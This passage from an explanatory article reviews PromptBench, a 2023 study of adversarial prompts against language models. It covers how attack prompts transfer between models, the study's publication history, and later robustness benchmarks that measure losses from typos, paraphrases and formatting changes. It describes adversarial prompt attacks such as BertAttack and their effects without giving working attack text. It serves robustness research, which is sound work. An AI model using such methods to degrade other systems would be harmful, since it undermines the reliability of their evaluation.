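Such second-hand prompts usually do much less damage than direct attacks. The BertAttack prompts that most harmed ChatGPT lowered T5's score by an average of 5 percent and that of UL2, a larger Google model, by 8 percent. Prompts made against T5 lowered ChatGPT's score by 18 percent, about half of BertAttack's average when it targets a model directly. Excluding Vicuna and the two word-level attacks, no transferred attack lowered a model's score by more than 9 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues called the transfer "successful" in the introduction to one version of the paper,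 but they call it marginal in the July 2024 version. They acknowledge that weak transfer may explain why the altered prompts did GPT-4 little harm in their main tests, which used ordinary samples.

GPT-4's collapse on AdvGLUE is hard to reconcile with this. If those prompts also came from attacks on ChatGPT, some of them transferred extremely well to GPT-4, at least in that they produced replies the scorer rejected.

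Weak transfer between models also limits what later researchers can learn by reusing the published prompts. A new model may withstand the prompts only because they exploit another model's weaknesses. Running the attacks again on the new model takes a lot of computation, since producing one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the whole dataset on average.

### Publication, a change of name and reuse

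Zhu and colleagues posted the first version on 7 June 2023, with 4,032 adversarial prompts. By October they had added Llama 2, and the count was 4,788. The fifth version, posted on 16 July 2024, introduced the new title, and an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) workshop published the study in its proceedings that November.

By then the old name belonged to the software library, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues described in *PromptBench* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024). The library includes attacks on prompts, as well as tools for loading datasets and models, writing prompts and analysing results. In May 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,606 stars and 190 forks, or copies, for the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to find again. People may use the library without running its attacks, so these numbers are poor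 evidence of how researchers regarded the 2023 findings.

The 2023 study and the 2024 library share the name PromptBench, which makes the study's reception harder to follow. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares robustness tests and lists PromptBench as covering changes to instructions but not word-level changes or paraphrases, although the 2023 attacks include both. However, that entry cites the 2024 library, and the 2023 study appears elsewhere in the paper as PromptRobust. Favourable treatment in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* carries less weight than an outside assessment would, because the survey shares authors with PromptBench.

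### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta, the Swiss university EPFL and Northeastern University, tests more recent models with a wider range of changes. It alters the question as well as the instruction, so it overlaps with research on altered samples. Most of the changes are mechanical, such as adding typos, deleting common words or putting spaces between words. A language model checked 100 items for each combination of benchmark and change, and three experts labelled some of the riskier ones. The question kept all the information needed to answer it in 99.8 percent of the cases judged.

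The table shows how many percentage points models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
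| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level column's results match PromptBench's finding that small surface errors hurt even strong models' performance. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may overstate the problem at higher reasoning settings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

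In the paraphrase column, most models in *Brittlebench* lose less than one point, with GPT-5 as the main exception. In PromptBench, by contrast, instructions rephrased through another language lowered models' scores by 24 percent on average, about as much as typos did. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the *Brittlebench* paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. Even so, their result and the stable averages in *Flaw or Artifact?* suggest that ordinary rephrasing harms current models' performance much less than PromptBench's figure implies.

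In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues built a test that puts each request in several equivalent wordings and records the worst result. This measure is closer to PromptBench's purpose than an average over random paraphrases. According to a review of the work in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), even high-performing open models did substantially worse on their worst wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

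PromptBench also found that worked examples in the prompt made models more robust. However, *Brittlebench* found that stray characters around the prompt were especially damaging when examples were present, with losses of up to 27 percent. Examples did make the ranking of models more stable.

The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is still mixed, much as it was in 2023. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 usually, but not always, resisted attacks better. *LANTERN* (2026), which altered multiple-choice questions and instructions, also found that larger models were not consistently more robust. In that study, minor typos lowered performance moderately. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" lowered it much more, but that change also makes the question harder, so it tests more than tolerance of sloppy input.

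Models that reason before answering are still sensitive to typos and changes in wording. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss under the three most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42 percent, when it answered directly, to 90 percent, but typos then reduced it to 70 percent.

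*Brittlebench* also measures something that PDR misses. If an altered prompt makes ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong, PDR is zero. Romanou and colleagues therefore record whether a model answers each question correctly under every version of the prompt, and divide the variance of those results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part, V<sub>item</sub>, reflects how much questions differ in difficulty. The second, V<sub>prompt</sub>, reflects how much the answer to the same question changes. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the versions, that question contributes p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer never changes and highest when the model is right half the time.

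V<sub>prompt</sub> made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits because the team ran each test only once, so they may include chance variation in a model's answers. The share can also be large for a model that makes few mistakes, because its total variance is small.

A small lead on a benchmark may therefore depend on how the questions happen to look. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. That figure counts any change in the order, including two closely matched models swapping places.

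These losses can't be compared directly with PromptBench's 33 percent, so they don't show that models have become several times more robust. PromptBench searches for harmful wording and reports the fraction of a score lost, while *Brittlebench* applies a fixed list of changes and reports the loss in percentage points. Even tests that appear to use the same typo may implement it differently. *perturber* (2026) offers 68 standard text alterations as a shared service so that different studies can apply exactly the same ones.
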